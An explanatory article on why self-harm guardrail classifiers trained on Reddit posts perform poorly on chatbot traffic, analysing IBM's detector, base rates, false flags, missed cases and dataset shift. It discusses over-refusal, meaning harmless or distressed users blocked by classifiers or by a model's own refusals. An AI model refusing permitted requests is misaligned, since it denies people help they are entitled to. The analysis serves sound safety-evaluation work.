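# Why safety classifiers trained on human-written text fail on LLM-generated text: self-harm detectors and false refusals

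## What a guardrail classifier does and how its errors are counted

A guardrail classifier, or detector, is a model that labels whether a text belongs to a risk category. It is separate from the large language model (LLM) it guards, and usually much smaller. Companies that run chatbots use detectors to catch hate speech, leaked personal data, instructions for violence, and messages about suicide and self-harm. Many detectors were trained on people's social media posts, but in a chatbot they have to label questions on any subject and answers written by an LLM. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector of this kind at IBM that did well on its own test posts but badly in use.

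### One message through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a user types "I can't keep doing this". The chatbot's software first sends this prompt to a detector, which turns the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The detector's last layer reduces those lists to a single score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the detector rates the text as more likely to belong to its target category, in this case self-harm. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator, say 0.5, the detector outputs a flag, which is its positive label. A separate set of rules, called the policy, then determines what to do with the flagged message: let it pass, add a warning, block it, or show the number of a crisis helpline. If the message passes, the LLM writes a response, which goes through the same steps.

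IBM's guardrail system keeps these steps in separate programs. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that sends each text to all the detectors at once. A Policy Manager then collects their findings and passes the text, blocks it or masks part of it. No detector has access to another's result, so only the Policy Manager can apply a rule that depends on two of them. For example, it might allow a person's name or mildly rude language, but block a sentence that combines a name with hate. The separation also lets operators in different countries or industries run the same detectors under different policies.

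OpenAI divides the work in much the same way in its classification service for developers. According to the service's guide, *Moderation*, developers get a score and a flag for each category, on both the prompt and the response, and should treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The guide also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it declines to do. When an application streams a response, showing it word by word, the scores arrive only after the LLM has finished, when the user may already have read it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that some products screen only the prompt and others only the response.

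### From flag to refusal

A false flag is a positive label on a harmless text. A false refusal is a harmless request or response that the system blocks. A false flag becomes a false refusal only if the policy is to block flagged text.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company automatically blocks ChatGPT responses that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, so a false flag deprives the user of an answer. A false flag does less harm on Claude.ai, where Anthropic runs a small suicide and self-harm classifier on conversations and a flag brings up a banner with links to helplines and trained counsellors. The classifier deliberately covers fiction on these themes too, and a novelist who sees the banner loses very little. IBM used OneShield to check what volunteers submitted to an open-source project. A flag held the submission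 until someone on a team of about ten people had looked at it, so a false flag caused a delay. Companies can also take other actions, and Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts the responses they are trying into six types.

An LLM can also refuse without any detector because it was trained to, and to the user this can look the same as a refusal triggered by a detector. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions on prevention research, and the model refused 0.075% of them. That figure measures only the LLM's own refusals, not how often the banner classifier raises a false flag.

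### Counting the errors

The table below uses invented counts for one day of messages to a chatbot.

| | Truly in the category | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that belong to the category, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of those texts that it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly belong to the category, 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

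This detector wrongly flags only one harmless message in fifty, but seven in ten of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber the others 99 to 1. People often confuse the false positive rate, which is the chance that a harmless message gets flagged, with precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are real. Someone who has written a harmless message cares about the first, and a reviewer who opens the flagged messages cares about the second. Accuracy, the share of all texts labeled correctly, is little help to either of them, since this detector scores 97.8% and one that never flagged anything would score 99%.

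All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it, the detector flags fewer texts, so the false positive rate and recall fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises. To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUPRC, ranges from 0 to 1.

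Prevalence also depends on what counts as one text. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, had psychologists play patients in chats with an LLM therapist, and had other psychologists label 1,134 of the patients' messages. Only 1.8% of the messages signalled a risk of self-harm and another 1.9% a risk of harm to others. But a quarter of the 67 conversations contained at least one such message. (The role-players had instructions to act out high-risk cases as well as low-risk ones, so neither figure is an estimate for a real service.)

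### Why builders use small models and forum posts

A detector adds delay and cost to every message it checks, which pushes builders towards small models. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors at IBM with around 30 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training; an LLM has several billion. They use a design that keeps 95% of the accuracy of a model like BERT-base, a standard small language model, and runs seven times faster on an ordinary processor. Many of them need no graphics processor. An LLM can do the same job with suitable instructions, but it tends to be slower. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a comparison of guardrail products, lists a delay of 0.966 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o in this role and 0.038 seconds for iad-v3, an open-source guardrail.

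A small classifier has to learn its category from labelled examples, often tens of thousands of them. Forums supply these with little work, because the forum's name serves as the label and nobody has to read the posts one by one. Zhang and Ren used 40,000 posts, with positive examples from r/SuicideWatch, a section of Reddit where people with suicidal thoughts find support from peers, and negative examples from r/teenagers. Labelling by hand is far more work. For their two benchmarks of text from deployed systems, Zhang and Ren had five people label each item and kept only the items on which all five agreed.

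Labeling posts by the forum they came from is easy, but the labels are crude. A post on r/SuicideWatch that comforts someone else would carry the same positive label as a post from a person in crisis. The negative examples all come from one forum for teenagers. One that Zhang and Ren print is a call for fellow Chilean teens. A user's request for help with a contract or a nursing exam is unlike anything in either set of examples.

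Forum posts differ from chatbot text in authorship and subject matter. Forum posts are human text, written by people, while a chatbot's responses are machine text, written by a language model. Prompts are mostly human text, but users may paste in machine text. The two forums together make up a closed domain, meaning text from a few known sources or topics. A general chatbot works in an open domain, where users may raise any topic. Data drift is any difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and the texts it is used on, including a difference in length. Achintalwar and colleagues found that some of their detectors struggled with long LLM outputs because the training examples had mostly been short.

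### What "self-harm" can mean as a label

What counts as an error depends on how a classifier's builders define self-harm, and definitions vary. The label may cover text in which a person discloses distress or an intention to hurt themselves. It may also cover text that encourages or depicts self-harm, or explains how to do it. Neutral and supportive discussion, such as a leaflet on warning signs or a friend's kind reply, fits neither definition but uses much of the same vocabulary.

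OpenAI's service gives separate scores for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, for statements of intent by the speaker, and for instructions. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the guide to a competing service, describes a single scale from 0 to 7. It places a remark to a colleague about "killing yourself over this project" at level 0, a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes at level 2, and a plea for advice from someone with thoughts of self-harm at level 3. The scale measures the consequences of showing the text to others, not the danger to the writer. Customers can also ask for a coarser scale that merges neighbouring levels, on which the sentence about Oedipus and the plea for advice get the same number.

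The right definition also depends on which side of the conversation the detector checks. ROOST, a non-profit that publishes open-source safety tools, offers a suicide-prevention classifier from the Canadian research institute Mila that reads only an LLM's responses. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the positive label means encouragement or instructions, because a chatbot has no distress of its own to disclose. Anthropic responds to a positive result with a banner, so it uses a broader definition that includes users who ask how to help somebody else.

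Zhang and Ren are inconsistent about what their detector should flag. They define self-harm as deliberate behaviour or intent that causes physical harm to oneself, but define the detector's target as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The positive training examples, meanwhile, come from a forum where people mostly disclose distress. A flag on a sad but harmless message could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

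Farinhas and colleagues classify messages by current risk. Their safe class includes past trauma without signs of present danger, depression without suicidal thoughts, and metaphors like drowning in work. Their detector reads the whole conversation up to the message in question, which helps with ambiguous sentences like "I can't keep doing this". Clinicians still disagree about some messages. The study's three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of the messages, but most messages were plainly safe. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. Some of the errors later counted against a detector will reflect this kind of disagreement.

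### Who each error hurts

When a false flag leads to a block, an ordinary user gets no answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* uses the term pseudo-harm for benign text that resembles harmful text enough to mislead a guardrail. A programmer's question about how to kill a child process is a likely example.

Being blocked does more harm to a person in distress, and the error counts may not include that harm. Suppose someone writes that they have been thinking about suicide, the classifier flags the message, and the chatbot turns them away. The flag is a false positive if the label means encouragement of self-harm. But if the label means disclosure, the flag is correct and the harm comes entirely from the policy of blocking flagged messages, so even a detector with perfect precision and recall would send that person away. Farinhas and colleagues argue that treating every emotional message as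 unsafe leads to needless escalation, damages rapport and makes people less willing to open up. LLMs also sometimes turn people away without a separate classifier. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines why, using eight models and posts that include 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch.

The detector can also miss a real case. The person then gets no helpline number, or the LLM's harmful answer reaches them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT had let through content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity" of a text, and said that it was adjusting its thresholds. Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite the company's estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each of them counted as one case, a drop of one percentage point in recall would mean missing about 12,000 more people a week.

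## A deployment report: IBM's self-harm detector

IBM's self-harm detector caught 96% of the real cases in its test set, but only 36% of those in text from an internal LLM platform. Zhang and Ren reported both figures in the industry track of a 2025 computational linguistics conference. The figures can be compared directly because they come from the same detector, although several details of the data remain unclear.

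### From words to a score

The detector has two parts. The first is a version of BERT that ignores capitalization. It converts each word or word fragment into a vector of 768 numbers.

The second part is a separable convolutional neural network (SepCNN), which picks out patterns in short runs of words. An ordinary convolution slides a window along the text and, at each stop, combines all the numbers from all the words in the window. A separable convolution does the same job in two cheaper steps. The depthwise step handles each of the 768 places in the vectors separately and combines its values across neighbouring words. The pointwise step then mixes the 768 results at each word. For a window of three words and an output of the same size, an ordinary convolution needs 3 × 768 × 768 weights, or about 1.77 million. A separable one needs 3 × 768 + 768 × 768, or about 0.59 million. (Zhang and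 Ren do not give their window size, so these numbers only illustrate the saving.)

A pooling layer then keeps the largest values across the text, so the output is the same size however long the text is. The last layer sums these values using learned weights, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the sum x into a score between 0 and 1.

DeLuca and colleagues, who describe the same detector, note that a SepCNN focuses on local features of a text. One alarming phrase in a long harmless message could therefore raise the score. Zhang and Ren don't include any of the detector's false flags from the logs, so it is hard to tell how often that happened.

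### Training posts from two forums

The 40,000 Reddit posts came from a public collection on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. According to Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*, which reproduces the collection's description, the compiler gathered every post made to r/SuicideWatch from the forum's opening in December 2008 to January 2021. The collection ends almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it can contain very little machine-generated text.

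One version of the collection also includes posts from r/depression under their own label. Zhang and Ren used only the posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, so their detector had no separate examples from people who were depressed but had not turned to the suicide forum. The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* was labelled with more care. It covers 11,129 people who posted on r/SuicideWatch and as many who did not, and both crowd workers and experts rated some of them for suicide risk.

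Zhang and Ren used 80% of their posts for training, 10% for validation (checking the model during development) and 10%, or 4,000 posts, for the final test. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,967 posts from r/SuicideWatch, of which the detector missed 78, and 2,033 from r/teenagers, of which it wrongly flagged 36.

The result is good, but the test was easy because its posts came from the same two forums as the training posts. A model could score well by learning how the forums differ in vocabulary and subject, without learning much about risk.

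### Logs from IBM and examples from volunteers

Zhang and Ren built two benchmarks to see how the detector did in use. The larger one has 20,000 items from the logs of an internal IBM platform that gives access to LLMs, where IBM has run OneShield since late 2023. DeLuca and colleagues put the platform's traffic at thousands of requests a day, some from people and some from programs. The logs hold more than 156 million prompts and responses. Five annotators labelled part of them, and Zhang and Ren drew the 20,000 at random from the items on which all five agreed.

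They do not explain how they chose the part of the logs that the annotators saw. If they chose it to include more self-harm, or less, the prevalence in the benchmark differs from that in the logs. Either figure would be a poor guide to the prevalence in a public chatbot, since people in crisis may be less likely to confide in a tool at work.

The other benchmark comes from InstructLab, an open-source project of IBM and Red Hat in which volunteers improve an LLM by writing examples of a skill or a piece of knowledge. A volunteer submits a file of examples as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files. Red Hat's contributor guide, *Chapter 3. Adding skills to your taxonomy tree*, calls for at least five examples in each file, each with a question and an answer. Some examples also have a context, a passage the LLM needs to answer the question. Zhang and Ren print one in which the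 context is a short note about a code change, the question is whether the note follows a certain format, and the answer is yes.

In the InstructLab project, OneShield held flagged submissions for a team of reviewers. Over three months, its bot checked 1,256 pull requests and flagged 8.25% of them, or about 104. DeLuca and colleagues describe these as code-of-conduct violations that the reviewers confirmed, but *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentage as the share with privacy violations. The bot screened for personal data, hateful or profane language and sexual content, so the 8.25% doesn't show how common self-harm content was.

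Early versions of the bot mistakenly treated historical figures and fictional characters as private individuals, and Asthana and colleagues used the reviewers' corrections to fix this. They estimate that the bot saved more than 300 hours of work, assuming a manual review takes 15 minutes. But 1,256 reviews at 15 minutes each come to 314 hours, so the estimate leaves almost no time for reviewing what the bot flagged.

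Zhang and Ren ran the self-harm detector on about 6,000 of InstructLab's examples and scored the contexts, questions and answers separately. At five examples per file, 1,256 pull requests would yield 6,280 examples, so the benchmark may well cover those pull requests. There may be fewer contexts than questions because Red Hat does not require a context for every type of skill.

### The results

| Text | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
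|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit test posts | 97.15% | 98.13% | 96.03% | 1.77% |
| IBM logs | 99.35% | 30.19% | 35.96% | 0.37% |
| InstructLab contexts | 98.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.87% |
| InstructLab questions | 99.30% | 2.63% | 12.50% | 0.62% |
| InstructLab answers | 98.75% | 12.66% | 62.50% | 1.15% |

Precision, recall and the false positive rate all fell on the deployment text. Accuracy in the strict sense, the share of all texts classified correctly, rose on all four sets, although Zhang and Ren describe a "significant drop in accuracy".

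Zhang and Ren report only percentages, but the counts below are consistent with their precision, recall and false positive rate for 20,000 items. The recall they report for two retrained detectors on the same logs is also consistent with a total of 89 real cases.

| IBM logs | Truly in the category | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 74 | 106 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 19,837 | 19,894 |
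| Total | 89 | 19,911 | 20,000 |

The detector caught 32 of the 89 real cases and missed 57. It also flagged 74 harmless items, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. These 131 errors gave it an accuracy of 99.35%. A detector that never flagged anything would miss all 89 real cases but make no other errors, for an accuracy of 99.56%. Never flagging anything would also be more accurate on InstructLab's questions and answers.

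The recall figure is imprecise because there were so few real cases. The 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 89 is about 27% to 46%. Even the top of that range is less than half the 96% recall on the Reddit posts, so chance does not explain the drop.

The F1 score of 16.42% that Zhang and Ren give for the log results is wrong. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and here it comes to about 33%. The printed value is half of that, as if someone had left out the 2. The other log figures are consistent with one another, so the mistake seems to affect only this score.

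### A handful of cases on InstructLab

The InstructLab results look even worse, but they rest on very few real cases. By the same kind of arithmetic, the detector caught one of eight questions that were truly about self-harm, and ten of 16 such answers. It caught none of the self-harm contexts, of which there were eight or nine if there were about 6,000 contexts in all. Catching one more question would have doubled recall on questions from 12.5% to 25%.

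The cases may also not be independent. If each file has five examples on one subject, two files could account for all eight questions.

The false flags are more informative because there are more of them. The detector wrongly flagged 37 questions, 69 answers and about 52 contexts, nearly 160 texts in total, against 11 correct flags. A reviewer would have opened about 14 harmless texts for each correctly flagged one, a much worse ratio than on the logs.

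One of the contexts that Zhang and Ren print combines a 19-year-old's post about ending their life with a request to learn Python and a cheerful answer on how to install it. The same post appears, word for word, among their examples of the Reddit text used to build the detector. Someone may have put it in the context to test the bot. If the annotators labelled the context as self-harm, which seems very likely, then a recall of zero means the detector missed a post from its own Reddit data. This is surprising, because the detector caught 96% of such posts in the test set. The post could be one of the few exceptions, or the software may have handled the contexts differently, but Zhang and Ren do not comment on it.

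The number of real cases among the answers is also inconsistent. The original detector's results fit 16 real cases, while the retrained detectors' results fit only six, even though the benchmark should be the same.

### Was there "a high level of false refusal"?

The detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of the harmless items in the logs, or about one in 270. At its false positive rate on the Reddit test, it would have made about 350 false flags instead of 74. The rate was highest on InstructLab's answers, where it wrongly flagged about one in 87. In their abstract, Zhang and Ren call such guardrails "almost unusable due to a high level of false refusal", which a user would probably take to mean that the detector often blocks harmless messages.

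The phrase makes more sense to someone who reviews the flags, because harmless items in the logs outnumber real cases by 224 to 1. If the platform handles 5,000 items a day, which is consistent with the "thousands" that DeLuca and colleagues report, the detector would produce about 26 flags a day at the benchmark's rates, and 18 or 19 of them would be false. One person could read them all in well under an hour.

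Zhang and Ren do not count how many of the flags led to refusals. They explain that when a user raises self-harm, OneShield also gives "meaningful and supportive information". After a false flag, an engineer might therefore get a supportive message and a helpline number instead of an answer, which is annoying but probably less so than a flat refusal.

The missed cases are a stronger reason to call the detector unusable. At 5,000 items a day, it would miss about 14 real cases and catch eight. An operator who relied on it to offer help would fail to reach most of the people who needed it, and could not discover this by reviewing only the flagged messages.

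Zhang and Ren report results at only one threshold, which they do not state. The false positive rate and recall both fell, which also happens when an operator raises the threshold, so the detector may just give lower scores to chatbot text of every kind. If so, a lower threshold would produce more false flags but recover some of the missed cases. Finding out how many would require the scores themselves or the AUPRC, and the paper gives neither.

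### Uncertain authors and missing borderline cases

The benchmarks can show how well the detector handles machine-written text only if we know which items a machine wrote. The logs mix user prompts with LLM responses, and Zhang and Ren report one set of scores for both, so the 57 missed cases could all be prompts or all be responses. Separate scores would have settled this with little extra work, since the logs presumably record which items are prompts and which are responses.

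InstructLab does have separate scores, but IBM's papers give conflicting accounts of who wrote the answers. Zhang and Ren call an answer "the model's response". DeLuca and colleagues write that the contexts, questions and answers all came from users, and Asthana and colleagues agree. Zhang is an author of all three papers. Red Hat's guide supports the second account, since under its instructions contributors are to supply the answer as well as the question. But the printed answer about Python opens with "Sure, I'd be happy to help", so a volunteer could easily have copied it from a chatbot. The answers are probably a mixture of human and machine text in unknown proportions.

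The dataset keeps only messages that all five annotators labeled the same way. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the messages on which people disagree, such as a bleak joke or a remark about not wanting to wake up. A detector is likely to do worse on those than on clear cases, so the reported figures may overstate its performance. The paper does not give the number of discarded items. If many were possible cases of self-harm, the true prevalence in the logs is higher than 0.4%.

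None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that the detector did far worse in use than on its test posts, because the gap in recall is so wide and discarding the hard cases should have narrowed it. But the results do not show which property of the new text caused the gap.

### Two hypotheses

Zhang and Ren offer two explanations. Hypothesis 1 is that "LLM-generated-text (Machine-text) is different from Human-text". They say human language is nuanced and shaped by personal experience and emotion, while an LLM produces text from patterns in large datasets and often leaves out emotional cues. A detector trained on raw posts by people in distress might then miss the same thoughts in an LLM's calm, tidy sentences.

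Hypothesis 2 is that "The application of LLM is much larger than the scope of training data". In other words, the detector was trained on a closed domain but used in an open one. For example, a gardener might ask how hard to cut back a dying rose. The detector's training data may have contained "cut" and "dying" mainly in posts from r/SuicideWatch, and its training would not have taught it that these words can be harmless.

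Both hypotheses can be true at once. If machine authorship causes the trouble, the detector should do badly on responses and fairly well on prompts, whereas if the range of topics causes it, the detector should do badly on both. The log scores cover prompts and responses together, so readers can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

The InstructLab scores are very weak evidence against the first hypothesis. The detector caught ten of 16 answers, which Zhang and Ren regard as machine text, but only one of eight questions. However, its false positive rate was also highest on the answers, which fits the first hypothesis better. If volunteers wrote the answers, the comparison is irrelevant to machine text. The samples are also too small to support a firm conclusion.

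Zhang and Ren then tested the first hypothesis by having a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and scoring the detector on the paraphrases. They tested the second by retraining the detector with text from the logs.

Neither hypothesis covers the rarity of real cases. About 49% of the Reddit test posts were positive, compared with 0.4% of the log items. A drop that large would sharply lower precision even if the log items resembled the Reddit posts in every other way. It would not lower recall, because recall depends only on the real cases.

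## Theory: what rarity and data drift each do to a detector

Self-harm is much rarer in the IBM logs than in the Reddit test posts. That rarity lowers precision but not recall, so something else must have caused the detector's recall to fall from 96% to 36%. A short formula shows how much of the fall in precision comes from rarity.

### From prevalence to precision

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, and suppose N texts pass through the detector. Of these, pN truly belong to the category, and the detector flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the detector flags (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves

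precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

On the Reddit test posts, p was about 49%, r was 96.03% and f was 1.77%, and the formula gives the 98.13% precision that Zhang and Ren published. If only p changes, to the 0.445% implied by the counts for the IBM logs, correct flags make up 0.00445 × 0.9603, or 0.427%, of all texts. False flags make up 0.99555 × 0.0177, or 1.762%. Precision falls to 0.427 / (0.427 + 1.762), or about 19.5%.

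So if the detector had kept its test-set recall and false positive rate, four out of five of its flags on the logs would have been wrong. Its actual precision was higher, at 30%. Rarity is therefore enough to explain the whole fall in precision, and whatever else changed between the forums and the logs raised precision a little. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any text is a real case, p/(1 − p), multiplied by r/f, the ratio of recall to false positive rate. This ratio was 54 on the Reddit posts and about 97 on the logs, because recall fell to three-eighths of its test value while the false positive rate fell further, to a fifth.

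The formula also gives the false positive rate an operator needs for half of all flags to be right. This happens when pr = (1 − p)f, so f must be pr/(1 − p).

| Prevalence | Precision at the Reddit test rates | Precision at the log rates | False positive rate at which half of flags are right, if recall is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93% |
| 0.445% | 19.5% | 30.2% | 0.43% |
| 0.05% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 0.048% |
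| 0.04% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 0.038% |

The prevalences of 0.05% and 0.04% come from OpenAI. At 0.04%, a detector with the error rates measured on the Reddit test would be right about once in every 47 flags. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless text in 2,600, compared with one in 56 on the Reddit test.

A test set the size of IBM's is too small to show that a detector is this good. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health AI called Ash, uses a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a check of n items finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. IBM's test set had about 2,033 harmless posts, so even zero false positives would only have shown that the false positive rate was below about 0.15%. That is three times the rate needed at a prevalence of 0.05%. Developers can at least publish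 projected precision next to their test scores, as *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) does for three guardrail models over a range of prevalences.

### How rare self-harm is in chatbot traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model behind OpenAI's moderation service. It reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm, a figure from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The self-harm label covered graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it, so a plain statement of distress may not have counted.

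OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives newer estimates. About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on the 0.15% figure in August 2026. The share of users is higher despite the stricter criterion because one alarming message is enough to count a user, however many ordinary ones they send. The relevant figure for a detector that labels one message at a time is the 0.05% of messages.

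IBM's 0.445% is nine times as high, perhaps because the annotators saw a sample with a higher share of self-harm content than the platform's ordinary traffic, or because they defined self-harm more broadly. If the true prevalence on the platform were 0.05%, the detector's precision there would be under 5%.

The share of texts that a detector flags is pr + (1 − p)f, where p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector with the Reddit test rates would flag 1.8% of messages, 36 times the true share. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that its own estimates could change materially, because small differences in method have large effects when the events are so rare.

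Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. For *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, and the study reports an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of missed cases, which is 0.5% of conversations for n = 600. That bound may be informative for a mental-health service, where risk is presumably much more common. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector that missed every real case would easily pass the same check, because 600 random messages would contain 0.3 real cases on average. An operator would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 real cases for testing recall.

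### Three kinds of drift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training data and new data. It follows Moreno-Torres and colleagues in dividing dataset shift into covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift and everything else.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. A detector trained on posts from two forums is now run on contracts, nursing questions and a chatbot's neat paragraph restating a user's wish to die. Markov and colleagues saw this shift at OpenAI, where classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on the company's traffic. Those texts were usually much longer and often included examples for the LLM to imitate. Zhang and Ren's two hypotheses, machine authorship and a wider range of topics, both describe changes in the inputs, so identifying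 the drift as covariate shift does not help to choose between them.

In prior probability shift, the prevalence changes but the texts within each class stay the same. For example, the share of posts from people in crisis might double on a student support forum during exams, while both they and the other posters write as they did before. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same because each is measured within a single class. If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, Bayes' theorem can correct them for the new prevalence. When prevalence falls from 49% to 0.445%, the correction divides the odds behind every score by about 216. A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes a probability of 31%. This lowers the scores without changing their order, so it amounts to raising the threshold.

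An operator can sometimes rule out a pure change in prevalence without labelling any texts. If recall and the false positive rate are fixed, the share of texts that the detector flags must lie between them, whatever the prevalence. IBM's detector has a false positive rate of 1.77% and a recall of 96.03%, but it flagged only 106 of the 20,000 log items, or 0.53%. That is too few even for traffic with no self-harm in it, so the texts themselves must have changed.

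A flag rate of 5% could have come from a prevalence of 3.4% or from a batch of unfamiliar harmless texts. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift.

In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a label for suicidal intent that excludes song lyrics, past intent and remarks about other people. Anthropic's banner classifier deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide. If a user pastes in a song about a suicide, a flag would be wrong under the first definition and probably right under the second. IBM's data may contain this shift, because the training labels came from the forum's name, while the labels for the logs came from annotators who read them. If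 the annotators counted depictions of self-harm as positive, some of the 57 misses could be texts the detector never learned to flag.

Missing context can have a similar effect. A request for help with a goodbye letter is ordinary from a retiring teacher but alarming from someone who has just described feeling hopeless. A detector that reads one message at a time receives the same words from both people and has to give them the same score. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress in such cases.

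These categories overlap. Suppose every text has one certain label, and someone deletes most of the r/SuicideWatch posts from the Reddit test set. The prevalence falls while the texts within each class stay the same, which is prior probability shift. But the overall mix of texts also changes while each text keeps its label, which is covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases where the texts within a class change too. The distinction matters for IBM's detector because its recall could fall only if the texts in the positive class had changed. Either the real cases in the logs read differently from the forum posts, or the annotators defined the class differently.

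### Two rules that fit the same forums

IBM's negative examples all came from r/teenagers, and negatives this narrow can lead to both false flags and misses. Suppose every r/SuicideWatch post contains "kill", "cut" or "pain", and none contains "guys", "lol" or "school". Every r/teenagers post contains at least one word from the second list and none from the first. Rule A flags a text if it contains "kill", "cut" or "pain". Rule B flags a text unless it contains "guys", "lol" or "school". Both rules label every forum post correctly, so training and testing on these forums give no reason to prefer one before they are used in a chatbot.

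| Text | True label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a loop that adds up a column. | Harmless | No flag | Flag |
| Cut the butter into small cubes. | Harmless | Flag | Flag |
| Which exercises ease knee pain? | Harmless | Flag | Flag |
| I want my life to be over. | Self-harm | No flag | Flag |
| Guys, I want my life to be over. | Self-harm | No flag | No flag |

Each rule gets four of the five texts wrong. Rule A wrongly flags the recipe and the medical question, and misses both real cases. Rule B wrongly flags all three harmless texts and misses the real case that begins with "Guys", a word that appeared only in harmless training posts.

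A wider set of negatives would include counterexamples to both rules. One harmless recipe is enough, since it can contain "cut" and lack the word "guys". Wider negatives might also help with the misses, though less directly. Once "cut" and "pain" no longer separate the classes, a classifier has to rely on some other feature, perhaps a first-person wish to be dead, which could also identify "I want my life to be over".

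A real detector works with vectors that represent meaning, so its mistakes are less crude than these. But Markov and colleagues found a similar mistake in early versions of their model, which labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They added 69,000 synthetic sentences that applied insulting descriptions to either groups of people or random objects, such as a black blanket. The model's average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They think the contrast helped because neither the group nor the insult was enough on its own for a positive label.

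IBM's detector seems to have behaved more like rule A, since its false positive rate fell from 1.77% to 0.37% on workplace text. Under something like rule B, the rate would have risen sharply. A classifier that depends on particular signs of distress will flag very little in code and contracts, but it will also miss people who express distress in other ways.

### A limit on the error after drift

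Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong in a new domain. Let S be the source domain, where the training texts come from, and T the target domain, where the classifier is in use. For any classifier h in a family of possible classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the target error, the probability that h mislabels a random text from the new domain. The source error, ε_S(h), is the same probability for the old domain. IBM's detector had a source error of about 2.85%, based on its accuracy on the Reddit test.

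The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from the source domain to the target domain. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. Rules A and B never disagree on the toy forums but disagree on two of the five chatbot texts, so if those five made up the whole target domain, ½d would be at least 0.4.

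The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. A change in the meaning of the label can make λ large, because a classifier that fits the old labels will be wrong under the new ones. (When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

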